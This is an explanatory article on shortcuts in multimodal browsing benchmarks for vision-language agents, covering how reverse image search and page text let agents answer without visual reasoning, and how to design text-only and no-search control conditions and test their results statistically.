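# Shortcuts in multimodal browsing benchmarks: how to detect and prevent them

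## What a multimodal browsing benchmark tests

A multimodal browsing benchmark is a set of questions about images that an AI system answers with the help of web search. The systems tested are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input (papers often call them multimodal large language models, or MLLMs). Each model runs as a browsing agent, which means it calls search and page-reading tools over several steps before answering. There are many such benchmarks. *DeepVoyager-VL* (2026), a paper on training these agents, reports scores on ten multimodal search benchmarks. Researchers use the scores to compare models and as evidence that a model can reason about what it sees while it searches.

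A model can answer many questions in multimodal browsing benchmarks by searching the web for the picture and reading the text on the pages that come back. This requires little analysis of the picture itself, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of visual ability.

### One item

*VisBrowse-Bench* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes one item with the steps an agent took on it. The picture is the poster for *Iron Man* (2008). The question starts from the person at the top right, who starred in a critically acclaimed 2023 film. It moves to that film's main poster, then to the character at its centre, and then to a scene in which this character talks with someone by the lake in Princeton. The final step is to name who played the character dressed in black.

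Each question has a short reference answer, averaging 1.5 words across the 169 questions and never longer than eight. The agent has five tools, makes one tool call per round and must answer within 15 turns. A program extracts the final answer and passes it to a judge model (here GPT-5.1) along with the question and the reference answer. The judge model outputs "yes" if the two answers mean the same thing and "no" otherwise. It does not receive the agent log, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.

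Other benchmarks have the same structure but different sizes and limits. Tao, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-Plus*, wrote 311 tasks with answers averaging 3.7 words and capped their agents at 20 rounds of search. They used GPT-4o as the judge, and when they checked its verdicts by hand, they agreed with all of them. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) has 300 questions, the same cap of 20 rounds, and five results per search. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *VisSearch-Bench*, allow 30 rounds and 60 tool calls, with five results per search, page text cut at 12,000 characters and at most 20 images per task. Some of their 204 tasks call for a complete set or an ordered list, so they compare answers by rules written for each task. These limits affect how much evidence can reach the model, so scores from runs with different limits are hard to compare.

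### What the tools return

The five tools in VisBrowse-Bench are close to a standard kit; BrowseComp-V³ and VisSearch-Bench use the same kinds.

| Tool | What the agent sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | a written query | titles, snippets and links of ranked web pages |
| Image search | a written query | pictures, each with a title and a link to its page |
| Reverse image search | a picture | similar pictures, each with a title and a link to the page that contains it |
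| Cropping | a picture and a region | the region as a new picture |
| Page reading | a link and a goal | a written summary of what the page holds on that goal |

Much of what a reverse image search returns is text. The *Google Lens API* documentation from SerpApi, a company that sells automated access to search engines, shows a sample response. Its first match has the title "Danny DeVito — Wikipèdia", a link to the Wikipedia article and a thumbnail. An agent that receives this response can read the man's name, and so could a text-only model, meaning a language model that gets no image input. In Google Cloud's *Detect Web entities and pages*, the sample output for a carnival photograph includes page titles and a "best guess" label, "rio carnival 2019 dancers". Google's help page for ordinary users lists AI overviews among the possible results of an image search, along with similar images and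 websites that contain the image. In all these cases, the search engine recognises what is in the image, and the model only has to read the text.

An agent can search with the question's whole picture (a whole-image search) or with a region it has cut out (a cropped search). For a cropped search, the agent must first decide which part of the picture is worth looking up.

Some set-ups give the model text in place of the images a search returns. In one of the search modes that Tao and colleagues tested, Google's model Gemini summarised the top ten image-search results, and the model under test received only those summaries and the original picture. The page-reading tool of Zhang and colleagues likewise returns a written conclusion. In *DeepVoyager-VL*, a search gives the agent only links with captions, and the agent has to call another tool to load an image it wants to see. A question whose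 answer lies in a photograph on a web page can test vision only if the tools let the model see that photograph.

### MMSearch

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *MMSearch*, which they believed to be the first benchmark of multimodal search. Of its 300 queries, 171 include a picture and 129 are text only. Some are about news from May to August 2024, which that year's models could not have learned in training. The others are about rare knowledge, and annotators checked that leading models at the time could not answer them unaided.

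If a query includes a picture, the pipeline first runs it through Google Lens, Google's reverse image search, and keeps a screenshot of the results in the model's input throughout the stages that follow. Every query then passes through the same three stages. In the first, requery, the model turns the question into a text query for an ordinary search engine, which returns eight websites. In the second, rerank, the model receives the title, snippet and top section of each website and picks the most useful one. In the third, summarisation, it receives that page's content (up to about 2,000 tokens of relevant text, plus screenshots) and writes the answer.

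Jiang and colleagues score each stage separately as well as the whole run:

final score = 0.75 × end-to-end + 0.05 × requery + 0.10 × rerank + 0.10 × summarisation

The end-to-end score is an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer and penalises both missing and extra words. The requery score measures how closely the model's query resembles one that an annotator wrote. For reranking, the model gets 1 point for picking a page that annotators marked as valid, 0.5 for one they were unsure about and 0 for an irrelevant one. The summarisation score is also an F1 score, but the model is given a page known to contain the answer. None of the four scores measures whether the model got any information from the image itself.

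The error analysis shows what the designers expected a competent model to do. One example is the question "When did this football player obtain the gold medal?" with a photograph of the player. Google Lens identifies the player, and the model should copy the name from the screenshot of the image search results into a text query. If the model ignores the screenshot, Jiang and colleagues count this as an "Excluding Image Search Results" error.

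Tao and colleagues object that many MMSearch questions "admit relatively fixed workflows", meaning that the same short sequence of tool calls is applied to every question, whatever the picture shows. This is a fair objection if the goal is to test visual reasoning, but Jiang and colleagues wanted to learn whether these models could work as search engines, and for that purpose reading the image search results is the right behaviour. An MMSearch score becomes misleading when it is cited as evidence of visual reasoning. Reported scores may also cover only some of the questions. *VSearcher* (2026), a later paper on training search agents, reports results only on the 171 queries with pictures.

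### BrowseComp and long searches

BrowseComp is a text-only benchmark from 2025, designed to require long searches. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the writer of each of its 1,266 questions began with the answer, a person, place or thing, and collected properties that together fit nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s with three actors: one born in Tennessee, one a Caribbean immigrant, and one whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than three decades. Checking a candidate takes minutes, but finding one can take very long because each property alone fits many people. The writers also made sure that another person could not solve the question within ten minutes and that the models of the day, including ChatGPT with browsing, failed on it.

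*AgentFugue* (2026), a paper on teams of search agents, reports that the questions were written so that no single search query reaches the answer. MMSearch's pipeline allows only one text query per question. Tao and colleagues noted in 2025 that, as a result, the benchmarks with pictures were far easier than the one without, even though real tasks with pictures often require deeper reasoning.

Longer searches alone would not fix this. BrowseComp, for example, requires long, hard searches that involve no vision. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that adding more image searches to a benchmark does not necessarily make the visual part of the task more complex.

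### What a score records

Accuracy is the share of a benchmark's questions that an agent answers correctly. Wu and colleagues note that it cannot show where an error comes from, such as searching in the wrong place, overlooking a visual candidate or combining evidence badly. It also cannot show whether the agent worked out a correct answer from the picture, read it under a matching photograph, remembered it from training or guessed. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, conclude that scores on existing benchmarks often reflect memory or text retrieval.

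A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without the visual reasoning the question was meant to require. Models commonly take shortcuts by following a fixed workflow, but a model can also take one by answering from memory. A fixed workflow is not always a shortcut, because its sequence of calls could in principle include a step that requires looking carefully.

Two newer benchmarks, BrowseComp-V³ and VisSearch-Bench, also report a Process Score, the share of intermediate results that the agent got right. The score is quite useful for analyzing wrong answers because it shows how far the agent got, but it is less useful for detecting shortcuts. Wu and colleagues give the same Process Score to different search paths that recover the same intermediate results, so a name taken from a page title counts as much as one worked out from a uniform or a logo.

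Benchmark builders want each question to have visual necessity, meaning that nobody can answer it once the visual evidence is removed or replaced with text. Wu and colleagues define a strict version, "Visual Indispensability", which requires that nothing else can replace the critical visual evidence. The possible substitutes they list are the question text, webpage titles, captions, text that software reads off an image, and the model's own knowledge.

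*DeepVoyager-VL* puts the idea into symbols. Let Y(q, S, R, K) be the set of answers consistent with the question q, the starting images S, the images R that the agent finds during the search, and all other evidence K. Two conditions must hold:

- Y(q, S, R, K) contains exactly one answer.
- Y(q, S, ∅, K) contains more than one, where ∅ means that the agent has found no images.

The answer can be determined only with the retrieved images. But if K covers only the sources the question writer collected, a question can pass the test and still be answerable without the images, because a page on the open web that the writer never saw may describe the decisive photograph in a caption.

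### Three claims about vision

The claim that a benchmark's questions require vision can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*The agent needs the picture to start.* In the football question, for example, "this football player" could be anyone without the photograph. This requirement is weak because a search engine can meet it by returning a name.

*The agent needs visual reasoning.* It has to work out something that it cannot get from a matching image on the web. Tao and colleagues chose images with several faint clues, such as tiny lettering, variations in uniforms or a broadcaster's on-screen graphics. The agent must use these clues to identify which of many nearly identical sports matches a frame comes from.

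*The agent needs visual evidence during the search.* An image it finds along the way must settle a point that text leaves open. The *Iron Man* item is meant to require this. In the log that Zhang and colleagues print, the agent crops the poster, recognises Robert Downey Jr., and by its second step has named from memory the film *Oppenheimer*, the lakeside scene with Albert Einstein, and the actors who played the two men. It still doesn't know which of them wears black, so it runs image searches for the scene. This requirement offers little protection, because an agent that guessed between the two actors at this point would be right half the time, and the judge model couldn't detect the guess.

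Zhang and colleagues accept that MMSearch-Plus and Zeng and colleagues' VDR-Bench require the agent to look closely at the starting picture. They object that once the agent has a name or caption from that picture, the rest of the task is text browsing. In VisSearch-Bench, 17 of the 204 tasks start with no picture but still require the agent to use pictures it finds while browsing.

Each claim also needs its own test. The condition in *DeepVoyager-VL* removes the images found during the search, which bears on the third claim. Removing the starting picture instead would test the first. Removal alone can't test the second, because an agent that needed only a name would also fail. The tester has to replace the picture with the name or a written description and see whether the agent can still answer.

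## How a fixed workflow finds the answer

The main shortcut in multimodal browsing benchmarks starts with a whole-image search and continues entirely in text.

### The routine

The agent starts with a question and a link to a picture, and then follows six steps:

1. Run a whole-image search on the picture.
2. Collect the titles of the matching pages, and their text if the tool provides it.
3. Pick the person, place or thing that the titles have in common.
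4. Put that name into the question in place of "this building" or "this player", and run a text search with the result.
5. Read the top pages.
6. Answer with the fact that fits the question.

Only step 1 needs pixels, and the search engine processes them. Most visual search engines compare the features of the user's picture with those of every indexed picture and return the pictures that are similar enough, according to *Exploring Image-to-Text Visual Search Using Open Source Models* (Liu, 2026). The agent just passes on a link, so a text-only model could do the same and read the titles that come back.

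Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a building and the question "What was this building before it renovated to be a museum?" A whole-image search returns a page titled "Sapporo Beer Museum – Wikipedia", and the answer is "Beer factory". Their figure shows that a text-only model could replace the vision-language model. At step 3 the agent has only one name to pick, and at step 4 it can use an ordinary search engine to find out what the Sapporo Beer Museum was before it became a museum. It could even guess from the word "Beer" in the title. It never has to notice anything about the building, such as its materials, age or signs of earlier use.

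Tao and colleagues point out that the text around a matching picture often contains the answer. When it does, the agent can skip from step 2 to step 6.

The routine works only if the search engine has indexed the picture or a very similar one, and the matching pages give the right name. The question must also depend on one main thing in the picture, and somebody must have written down the fact it asks for. The museum question meets all these conditions.

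An agent can also run the routine on a question that doesn't need it. *WebWatcher* (Geng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes training a browsing agent of the same name and includes its log for a KenKen, a number puzzle in which the digits in each row and column must differ. The agent needs to read the grid from the picture and do some arithmetic. Instead, it first searches with the whole image, which returns lesson plans about KenKen. It then runs a text search and visits a company's blog post about documentation, because the result's title includes "4x4 KenKen puzzle". It reads the grid only at the fourth step. The solution it finally checks has repeated digits in two rows and fails one of the arithmetic tests, but the agent gets the point because the top row, 4312, matches the reference answer.

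### Other ways around the picture

Agents can reach an answer in at least four other ways. Some require a little vision, and an agent can combine several on one question.

**The wording gives the subject away.** Zeng and colleagues describe how this happens. Each condition in a question defines a set of candidates, and a solver who takes the intersection of these sets is often left with very few. Let C₁, …, Cₙ be the sets of things that satisfy each written condition, and let V be the set of things consistent with the picture. The full question picks out

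C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ ∩ V

If the written conditions alone leave one candidate, V can't narrow the set any further and the picture is redundant.

The *Iron Man* item in VisBrowse-Bench has this weakness. Many critically acclaimed films came out in 2023, but the conversation by the lake in Princeton points to *Oppenheimer*. A solver could therefore identify the scene and narrow the answer to two actors without seeing the *Iron Man* poster, though finding out which actor wears black may still require another picture.

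Question writers add conditions so that only one answer is correct, but each added condition also makes the answer easier to find without the picture.

**The model uses memory.** A model may recognise what is in the picture, or it may recall the fact that answers the question. OpenAI's o3 (2025) correctly answered 31.2% of the geography questions in MMSearch-Plus with no tools, while people with a browser correctly answered 20.3%. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the broad geographic knowledge of such models, which often recognised rare places. Recognising a place this way still requires the picture, but the model skips the search.

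Recalling the answer is a more serious problem for a browsing benchmark, and it is hard to see in a log. In the *Iron Man* log, the agent names both actors from memory before running a text search about who played Einstein. One result is an article naming Tom Conti, so a reader who looked only at the tool calls would conclude that the agent had found the name by searching.

This route also gets easier over time, so a question that passes a memory check now may fail it later. Tao and colleagues report that some of their questions originally required a search but became answerable without one because newer models could recognise the people, objects or figures in them.

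**The model reads text in the image and then runs only text searches.** One MMSearch-Plus item pairs a photograph of a 2025 concert with the question "What was the singer's performance time?" The photograph contains lyrics, festival signs and a distinctive stage prop. In the intended solution, the agent uses these clues and a crop of the singer to identify the artist and the event, then finds the official schedule. But an agent could also search for the lyrics to find the song and for the festival's name to find the schedule, without ever running an image search.

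Models usually treat lettering this way. Tao and colleagues used text-recognition software to find tasks whose pictures contain writing, and read a sample of the logs. In 8 of 10 logs from o3 and 7 of 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model copied the words and used only text search. The models rarely searched with the lettered part of the picture, and generally did so when the spelling seemed uncertain or when they used the layout or font as a clue. The samples are small, but the behaviour makes sense because a name is usually a more precise query than a picture of it.

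This route requires pixels, because something has to read the sign. The visual ability needed depends on the picture. Finding a few blurred letters on a uniform tests perception, but a large banner is much easier to read. A separate tool can do it, such as the one in WebWatcher that extracts the words in a picture as plain text.

**The picture supplies one name, and every later step uses only text.** In the museum example, the agent gets the name without effort, while in other questions it has to look carefully at the picture.

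Another MMSearch-Plus item shows a video game character. The task is to list the games that the game's publisher released in 2024, except those released through its white-label publishing service. In the log that Tao and colleagues print, the agent zooms in on the character and runs a cropped search, and the results identify the game as *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The agent still has to find the publisher, its 2024 releases and the ones to exclude, which may take many searches, but these can all be done with text alone.

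VDR-Bench has the same structure by design. Zeng and colleagues first establish what a cropped region shows, then lengthen the question by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related. Their examples include questions about the city where a company is headquartered, when its logo is in the picture, and the birth year of a building's architect. These questions can test whether an agent finds and identifies the logo or the building. The added links make the search longer but not visually harder.

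### Why benchmarks invite the routine

Some benchmark builders write questions in text first and add the pictures afterwards. Geng and colleagues did this for BrowseComp-VL, which has 399 questions at two levels of difficulty.

For the easier level, they followed links from sources such as Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub, and had GPT-4o write questions and answers from the text they collected. For the harder level, they started from a Wikipedia page and followed three links from each page, to a depth of three. This gives a tree of

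(3⁴ − 1) / (3 − 1) = 40 pages.

They sampled groups of linked pages from the tree, and GPT-4o wrote a question that named the things on the path from the starting page to the target. It then rewrote the question with vaguer descriptions, such as a rough period instead of an exact date. The process used no pictures up to this point.

To convert the questions, Geng and colleagues first dropped targets that a picture can't show well, such as dates. They used Google to find two web images of each remaining target. GPT-4o then replaced the target's name in the question with a phrase such as "this entity" or "the object in the image". Each text question produced two picture questions with the same answer.

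The routine reverses this conversion. The builders replaced a name with a picture that a search engine had indexed, so the agent can use a search engine to identify the name from the picture. It can then put the name back into the question to recover the original text question, which is the source of any remaining difficulty.

Geng and colleagues discarded questions that the rewriting had left unchanged and questions where the target's name or an alias was still visible. They used GPT-4o to remove pictures that fitted the question and answer poorly. As a final check, they had GPT-4o answer a short query about the picture from the images and their captions, and dropped the question if it failed.

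These checks are good for removing broken questions, but none of them tests whether a model can still answer without the picture. The final check may even make the shortcut easier, because it favours pictures that a model can readily identify, and the captions allow an item to pass based on text.

WebWatcher's tool calls fit this account. On BrowseComp-VL, 62% of its calls were text searches, and far fewer were image searches. On MMSearch and two other picture benchmarks, image searches made up around a third of its calls or more. This is partly because of the tools. WebWatcher is instructed that image search "should only be used once", and it has no cropping tool. But one image search is enough if the agent only needs a name from the picture.

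Geng and colleagues start from text because, they argue, questions that a language model writes directly from images tend to be shallow and take only one step. Their method produces longer chains of reasoning and scales easily, yielding about 100,000 training questions after filtering. Zeng and colleagues object that this kind of single-step conversion produces questions prone to shortcuts. Both points are right, because the method makes questions harder in text but does little to make them harder visually.

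An agent could follow the fixed workflow on every question and still pass a filter that counts tool calls. Geng and colleagues removed logs with fewer than three tool calls from their training data, to encourage multi-step reasoning over shortcuts. But the workflow takes three calls: an image search, a text search and a page visit.

The choice of picture matters even when the question wasn't converted from text. According to Tao and colleagues, many MMSearch images contain a single dominant subject, which quickly gives the search a starting point. If one building fills the frame, the pages with matching pictures are likely to be about that building. But for a question about one of ten players in a picture, the matching pages may describe the match without identifying each player. Benchmark designers who look for pictures by name will tend to get ones with a single dominant subject, because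 search engines favour clear pictures of the thing requested.

Pictures copied from the web also tend to have other copies online with useful titles. Zeng and colleagues use the term "perfect retrieval" for cases where the search engine finds the same picture or a near-duplicate, together with text that identifies it. The difficulty of the question then depends mostly on whether the search engine has indexed a copy. Two agents with equal visual ability could get different scores because they use different search engines.

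### Skill or shortcut?

Tao and colleagues argue that on such questions a model that cannot process images could compete with one that can. The search engine finds the page and the text on the page contains the answer, so vision is used only for "image-source cross-validation", their term for checking that the picture on the page matches the one in the question.

They argued this about earlier benchmarks but tested only models that could process images. Zeng and colleagues later provided some support when they found that a text-only model with text search answered 45% of MMSearch's picture questions from a written caption. Their test differs from the routine because the model received a caption instead of image search results, but it shows that a model can answer many of these questions without the picture itself.

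This argument has limits, because matching a picture to its source is still a visual task and search engines make mistakes. In the *Clair Obscur* log, Gemini compares each search result with the question's picture and notes how well they match. For the first result, it notes the same face, beard and dark coat. Another result leads to the Instagram page of an account called "gamescardnet", and the summary of that page presents the account as the game's publisher. An agent that reads only text has to use titles and summaries to decide which results to trust. Seeing the picture is therefore most useful when the results conflict, and adds little in the museum example, where the title is enough.

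Even here, the model under test can rely on Gemini's note instead of making the comparison itself. The system as a whole needs vision, but the model being scored may only read the note.

Running the routine also takes some skill, which models sometimes lack. Tao and colleagues found 23 easy questions that o3 answered correctly when given image search results but got wrong when it could choose its own tools. In 9 of the 10 logs they read, o3 never ran an image search, apparently treating its own interpretation of the picture as sufficient. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, did better with a fixed routine than with a free choice of tools. It scored 13.5% on the whole benchmark with the image search results supplied and 6.1% when it had to search for itself. It made 421 invalid image-search calls across 45 tasks.

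The routine is often what a user wants, too. If someone photographs a building and asks what it used to be, an agent serves them well by finding the museum's page and reading it. Reading can also be the hard part. Jiang and colleagues reproduce a travel article about the Akita Museum of Art in Japan. The article explains that a search result listing the museum as permanently closed refers to its old site. The new museum is open and charges 300 yen for the gallery, while the café and shop are free to enter. An agent that gets this right is useful, even though it didn't need to look at anything.

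Zeng and colleagues doubt that these benchmarks are realistic even as tests of practical search. They argue that outside a benchmark, relevant evidence is spread over pictures with different viewpoints, resolutions and settings, and rarely comes as an exact duplicate of the user's picture. If so, a benchmark made of copied web pictures will overstate how well the routine works on a new photograph. This problem is separate from the one about vision and simpler to fix, because builders who want to test a search assistant can use new photographs and let agents follow any routine.

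Whether the routine is legitimate therefore depends on what the builder claims to measure. To test a claim, the builder can ask whether it would still be true if the agent had answered every question with the six steps above.

| Claim about the agent | Would it still be true? |
|---|---|
| It can answer questions about pictures that are already on the web | Yes |
| It can answer questions about users' own photographs | Only if the test pictures resemble them |
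| It can identify what is in a picture | No, because the search engine identified it |
| It can reason about details in a picture | No, because it never had to examine any |
| It can find and use visual evidence on web pages | No, because it used only their text |

The agent uses the tools that the builders gave it and breaks no rule, so the routine isn't cheating. The mistake is in what builders claim the score measures. Geng and colleagues, for example, describe BrowseComp-VL as requiring both browsing across many pages and "fine-grained visual grounding", which means tying an answer to specific details in an image. Their method of building the questions supports the claim about browsing but gives little reason to believe the one about visual grounding.

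## Designing text-only and no-search baselines

A benchmark builder can estimate how much of a score comes from shortcuts by running the benchmark again under a control condition, with something such as the image or search access removed. If the agent does almost as well without the image, the image contributed little to its score. Removing exactly what the test is about is hard, because visual information reaches an agent by several routes and blocking one usually leaves others.

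### Eight conditions

| Condition | What it removes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The picture and all tools | How many answers the wording gives away or the model can guess |
| Picture without search | All tools | How many answers the model can see or remember (the no-search baseline) |
| Caption without search | The pixels and all tools | How much of the no-search score survives a written description |
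| Caption plus text search | The pixels and image search | Whether a description is enough to start a text search that reaches the answer |
| Picture plus text search | Image search and cropping | How much the agent depends on searching with pictures |
| Whole-image search only | Text search and cropping | How often one search with the uncropped picture is enough |
| Page text | The picture; a text-only model gets the page text that a reverse image search finds | Whether the fixed workflow succeeds when the model sees nothing |
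| All tools | Nothing | The full score, for comparison |

Zeng and colleagues ran six of these conditions, counting whole-image search plus text search as the all-tools condition. They left out the question-only and page-text controls.

Most of the information comes from comparing pairs of rows. The gap between "question only" and "picture without search" measures how much the picture helps when the model has no tools. The gap between "caption plus text search" and "picture plus text search" measures how much more the picture helps than a caption does when the model can search text.

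The question-only control takes little compute, but it is easy to run badly. If a model replies that it can't see a picture, it scores zero, which doesn't show whether the question can be answered without one. The prompt should therefore tell the model to give its best guess. One attempt per question is also too few when the wording leaves two candidates, as in the *Iron Man* item, because a model that guesses between them will miss half the time.

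### The page-text control

The page-text control gives the model only the text that the search engine found. It is the most direct test of the claim, made by Zhang and colleagues among others, that the search engine handles the visual recognition and the model only reads.

Captions are a poor substitute for page titles. A caption of the museum photograph might mention only a large brick building, while the title of the matching page names the Sapporo Beer Museum. A model could fail with the caption and still succeed with the title, so a caption control can miss the shortcut the builder is looking for.

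A builder can run the page-text control in four steps:

1. A program sends each uncropped picture to a reverse image search and saves the titles, links and text of the matching pages.
2. The program discards every image and cuts the text to the length that the agent would see with all tools.
3. The model receives the question and the saved text. It may run text searches and read more pages, but it never receives a picture.
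4. The usual judge scores the answer.

No model makes any choices in the first two steps, so they involve no visual judgement. Running the control once without text search would also be useful, as it would show how often a matching page already contains the answer.

A text-only baseline's score depends on the model used. Zeng and colleagues gave three models the same captions of MMSearch pictures, along with text search. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 33.3% of the questions, Qwen3-VL-30B 38.0%, and Tongyi-DeepResearch, a text-only model trained for long searches, 45.0%. Since the captions were the same, the spread of nearly 12 points came from other differences, such as skill at searching. If a benchmark builder compares a text-only specialist with a general vision-language model, the specialist's better searching can hide how much the missing picture lowers the score. The safest comparison uses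 the same vision-language model with and without the picture. A dedicated text-only model is then a useful second check.

A high score on this control shows that the fixed workflow can answer many of the questions, and the item-by-item results identify which ones. A low score is harder to interpret, because the questions may require visual reasoning or the image search may have needed a crop of the picture instead of the whole. A program can test the second possibility by searching with a fixed grid of crops, which also requires no visual judgement.

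### How visual information gets past a control

A caption written by a strong vision model may name the person or building in the picture, which gives the model under test the result of visual recognition as text. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to write their captions and tested models including the much smaller Qwen3-VL-30B. On BrowseComp-VL without search, the smaller model scored 31.3% with captions and 29.6% with the pictures. The difference is small and may be chance, but captions that only lost information would probably lower the score.

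One remedy is to write two captions for each picture, one that describes only appearance and one that may name whatever the captioner recognises. The gap between the model's scores with the two captions shows how much depends on recognition. Another remedy is to have the model under test write its own captions, so that they contain nothing it couldn't have recognised itself.

Captions can also mislead in the other direction. A general description may omit a detail needed to answer the question, such as the lettering on a sleeve. If the model then fails, the result shows only that this caption was inadequate, and a better one might have been enough.

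Replacing images with captions also changes how a system handles its evidence. *SMMBench* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems, which store information for an agent and retrieve it later. It ran two of these systems both with images and with captions by GPT-4.1, using the same model to answer the questions. With captions, MIRIX's average score fell from 0.316 to 0.250, while MemGPT's rose from 0.271 to 0.371. SMMBench tests memory rather than browsing, but these results show that a caption control on a single system can give a misleading impression of the questions.

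In Tao and colleagues' framework, Gemini summarises each search result and notes how well the result matches the question's picture. A text-only model given these notes would have the result of a visual comparison.

This leak would be easy to miss because the framework stores its image-search summaries for each picture and reuses them across runs. Someone adding a text-only control to such a framework might well reuse them too.

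The agent in *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) creates a similar problem by summarising each page itself for a particular goal. An agent that has been given the picture may include details from it in the goal or the summary. For a text-only control, the summariser must not receive the picture or any earlier part of the agent log. It is simpler to pass on the page text directly. The page reader of Wu and colleagues returns cleaned text without a summary.

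A model without image search can still see any picture included in the question. In Tao and colleagues' tests, o3 scored 37.0% with text search alone and 36.0% with both text and image search. In both cases o3 could look at the picture and put what it saw into a text query, so the scores don't show that the questions can be answered without vision.

The search limit also complicates this comparison. Each round of text search contained three to five queries, while a round of image search contained only one, and both counted towards the same limit of 20 rounds. Removing image search could therefore leave room for more text searches. Although the totals were similar, the effect of image search varied widely by subject. It helped with film and television, where o3 scored 42.5% with both kinds of search and 30.0% with text search alone. In geography, o3 scored 35.9% with both and 43.8% with text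 search alone.

A model can still see the image after its cropping tool is removed. Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the 209 tasks in *AGENTVISTA* from detailed photographs, screenshots and diagrams. Agents can search the web, search for images, read pages, and run code that crops or measures a picture. The researchers tested two models with some of these tools removed, adapting the prompts slightly to fit.

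| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.27% | 17.70% |
| Search and page reading only | 26.32% | 13.40% |
| Image processing only | 20.10% | 17.22% |
| None | 18.18% | 13.40% |

AgentVista's search-only run removes the image-processing tools but still shows the model the picture, so it measures how much each model benefits from the tools, not whether the tasks require vision. Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.95 points, or two tasks, and Su and colleagues suggest that its perception is good enough to pick up the clues without zooming in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 4.3 points, or nine tasks. Su and colleagues' error analysis suggests that the tasks do require vision, since misidentifying something in a picture was the most common cause of failure in all four models they examined.

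Removing image search also removes the titles and links that come with the images. *Visual-Seeker* (2026) reports that removing either an agent's cropping tool or its image search lowered the score most on VisBrowse-Bench. The paper interprets the drop without image search as a sign that this benchmark requires visual evidence. That is plausible, but some of the drop may come from losing the titles.

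A cleaner control keeps every tool and hides only the returned images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *WeAgent-MMSearch* with a search agent they had trained, running each condition three times. On VisTarget-Bench, their own set of 150 tasks that require reading an image found during the search, the average score fell from 30.2% to 10.4%. On MMSearch it fell only from 77.8% to 71.5%. The standard deviations between runs were about 1 point or less, so either drop is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the agent had been trained with returned images visible, so hiding them also put it in an unfamiliar situation, and the drops may overstate how much the tasks depend on the images.

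### Two measures of what a control keeps

Let F be the set of items that the agent solves with all tools, and C the set that it solves under the control. Two shares are useful:

- score retained = |C| / |F|
- same items solved = |C ∩ F| / |F|

The share of its score that an agent retains under a text-only or no-search control is based on total scores, while overlap counts only the items that the agent solved in both the control and full conditions. These measures differ whenever the agent solves items under the control that it missed in the full condition. For example, an agent that solves ten items with all tools and ten different items under the control retains 100% of its score but has no overlap.

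The score retained can also exceed 100%. On MMSearch-Plus, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score in the control, which supplied image search results, was 221% of its score when it ran its own searches. This happens when an agent uses its tools badly, which makes its full score a poor reference point. The builder should repeat the comparison with a more capable agent.

The agent can answer from memory in either condition, which raises both shares. Tao and colleagues therefore also report scores on the 239 of their 311 tasks that no tested model could answer without search.

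Calculating the second share requires results for each item. Su and colleagues' percentages show that Gemini 3 Pro solved 57 tasks with all tools and 55 without image processing, but not how many it solved in both conditions. Wu and colleagues report how many answers changed, so both shares can be calculated for VisSearch-Bench.

### A worked example: VisSearch-Bench

Wu and colleagues tested three models in three conditions with search. The starting pictures, where a task has them, stay in the input every time, so none of these conditions is a blind test. They differ in what the agent can get from the web:

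- *Text* provides text search and page reading.
- *Caption* adds image search and reverse image search, but the agent receives written descriptions of the retrieved images. The same model writes the descriptions in separate calls.
- *Full* lets the agent see the retrieved images and crop pictures.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, solved 46 of the 204 tasks in the Full condition. In the Caption condition it solved 39, failing 20 of the original 46 but solving 13 others. In the Text condition it solved 25, failing 26 of the original 46 but solving 5 others. Without any tools, it solved 4.

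With the descriptions, the agent therefore kept 85% of the score (39/46) but solved only 26 of the same 46 tasks (57%). With text tools alone, it kept 54% of the score and solved 20 of the same tasks (43%).

The total fell by seven tasks from Full to Caption and by another 14 from Caption to Text. This suggests that two-thirds of the drop came from losing image search altogether, including its titles and image descriptions. The other third would have come from losing direct sight of the retrieved images and the ability to crop, but Wu and colleagues' design can't separate these last two effects.

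#### Testing the difference

The exact McNemar test is suited to this kind of data, where the same items have a right-or-wrong result in two conditions. It ignores the items whose result didn't change. Let b be the number lost and c the number gained. If the control makes no difference, each changed item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With n = b + c and m the smaller of b and c, it is

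p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (If b = c, then p = 1.)

For captions, b = 20 and c = 13, which gives p = 0.30. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten. For text tools, b = 26 and c = 5, which gives p = 0.0002.

A confidence interval shows how large the drop could be. With N items, an approximate 95% interval for the drop in accuracy is

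(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

The table applies both formulas to the counts that Wu and colleagues report for all three models.

| Model and control | Solved: Full, control | Lost, gained | Score retained | Same items solved | Drop in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Caption | 46, 39 | 20, 13 | 85% | 57% | 3.4 (−2.1 to 8.9) | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Text | 46, 25 | 26, 5 | 54% | 43% | 10.3 (5.1 to 15.5) | 0.0002 |
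| Qwen3.5-397B, Caption | 32, 30 | 10, 8 | 94% | 69% | 1.0 (−3.1 to 5.1) | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Text | 32, 17 | 20, 5 | 53% | 38% | 7.4 (2.7 to 12.0) | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, Caption | 15, 13 | 8, 6 | 87% | 47% | 1.0 (−2.6 to 4.6) | 0.79 |
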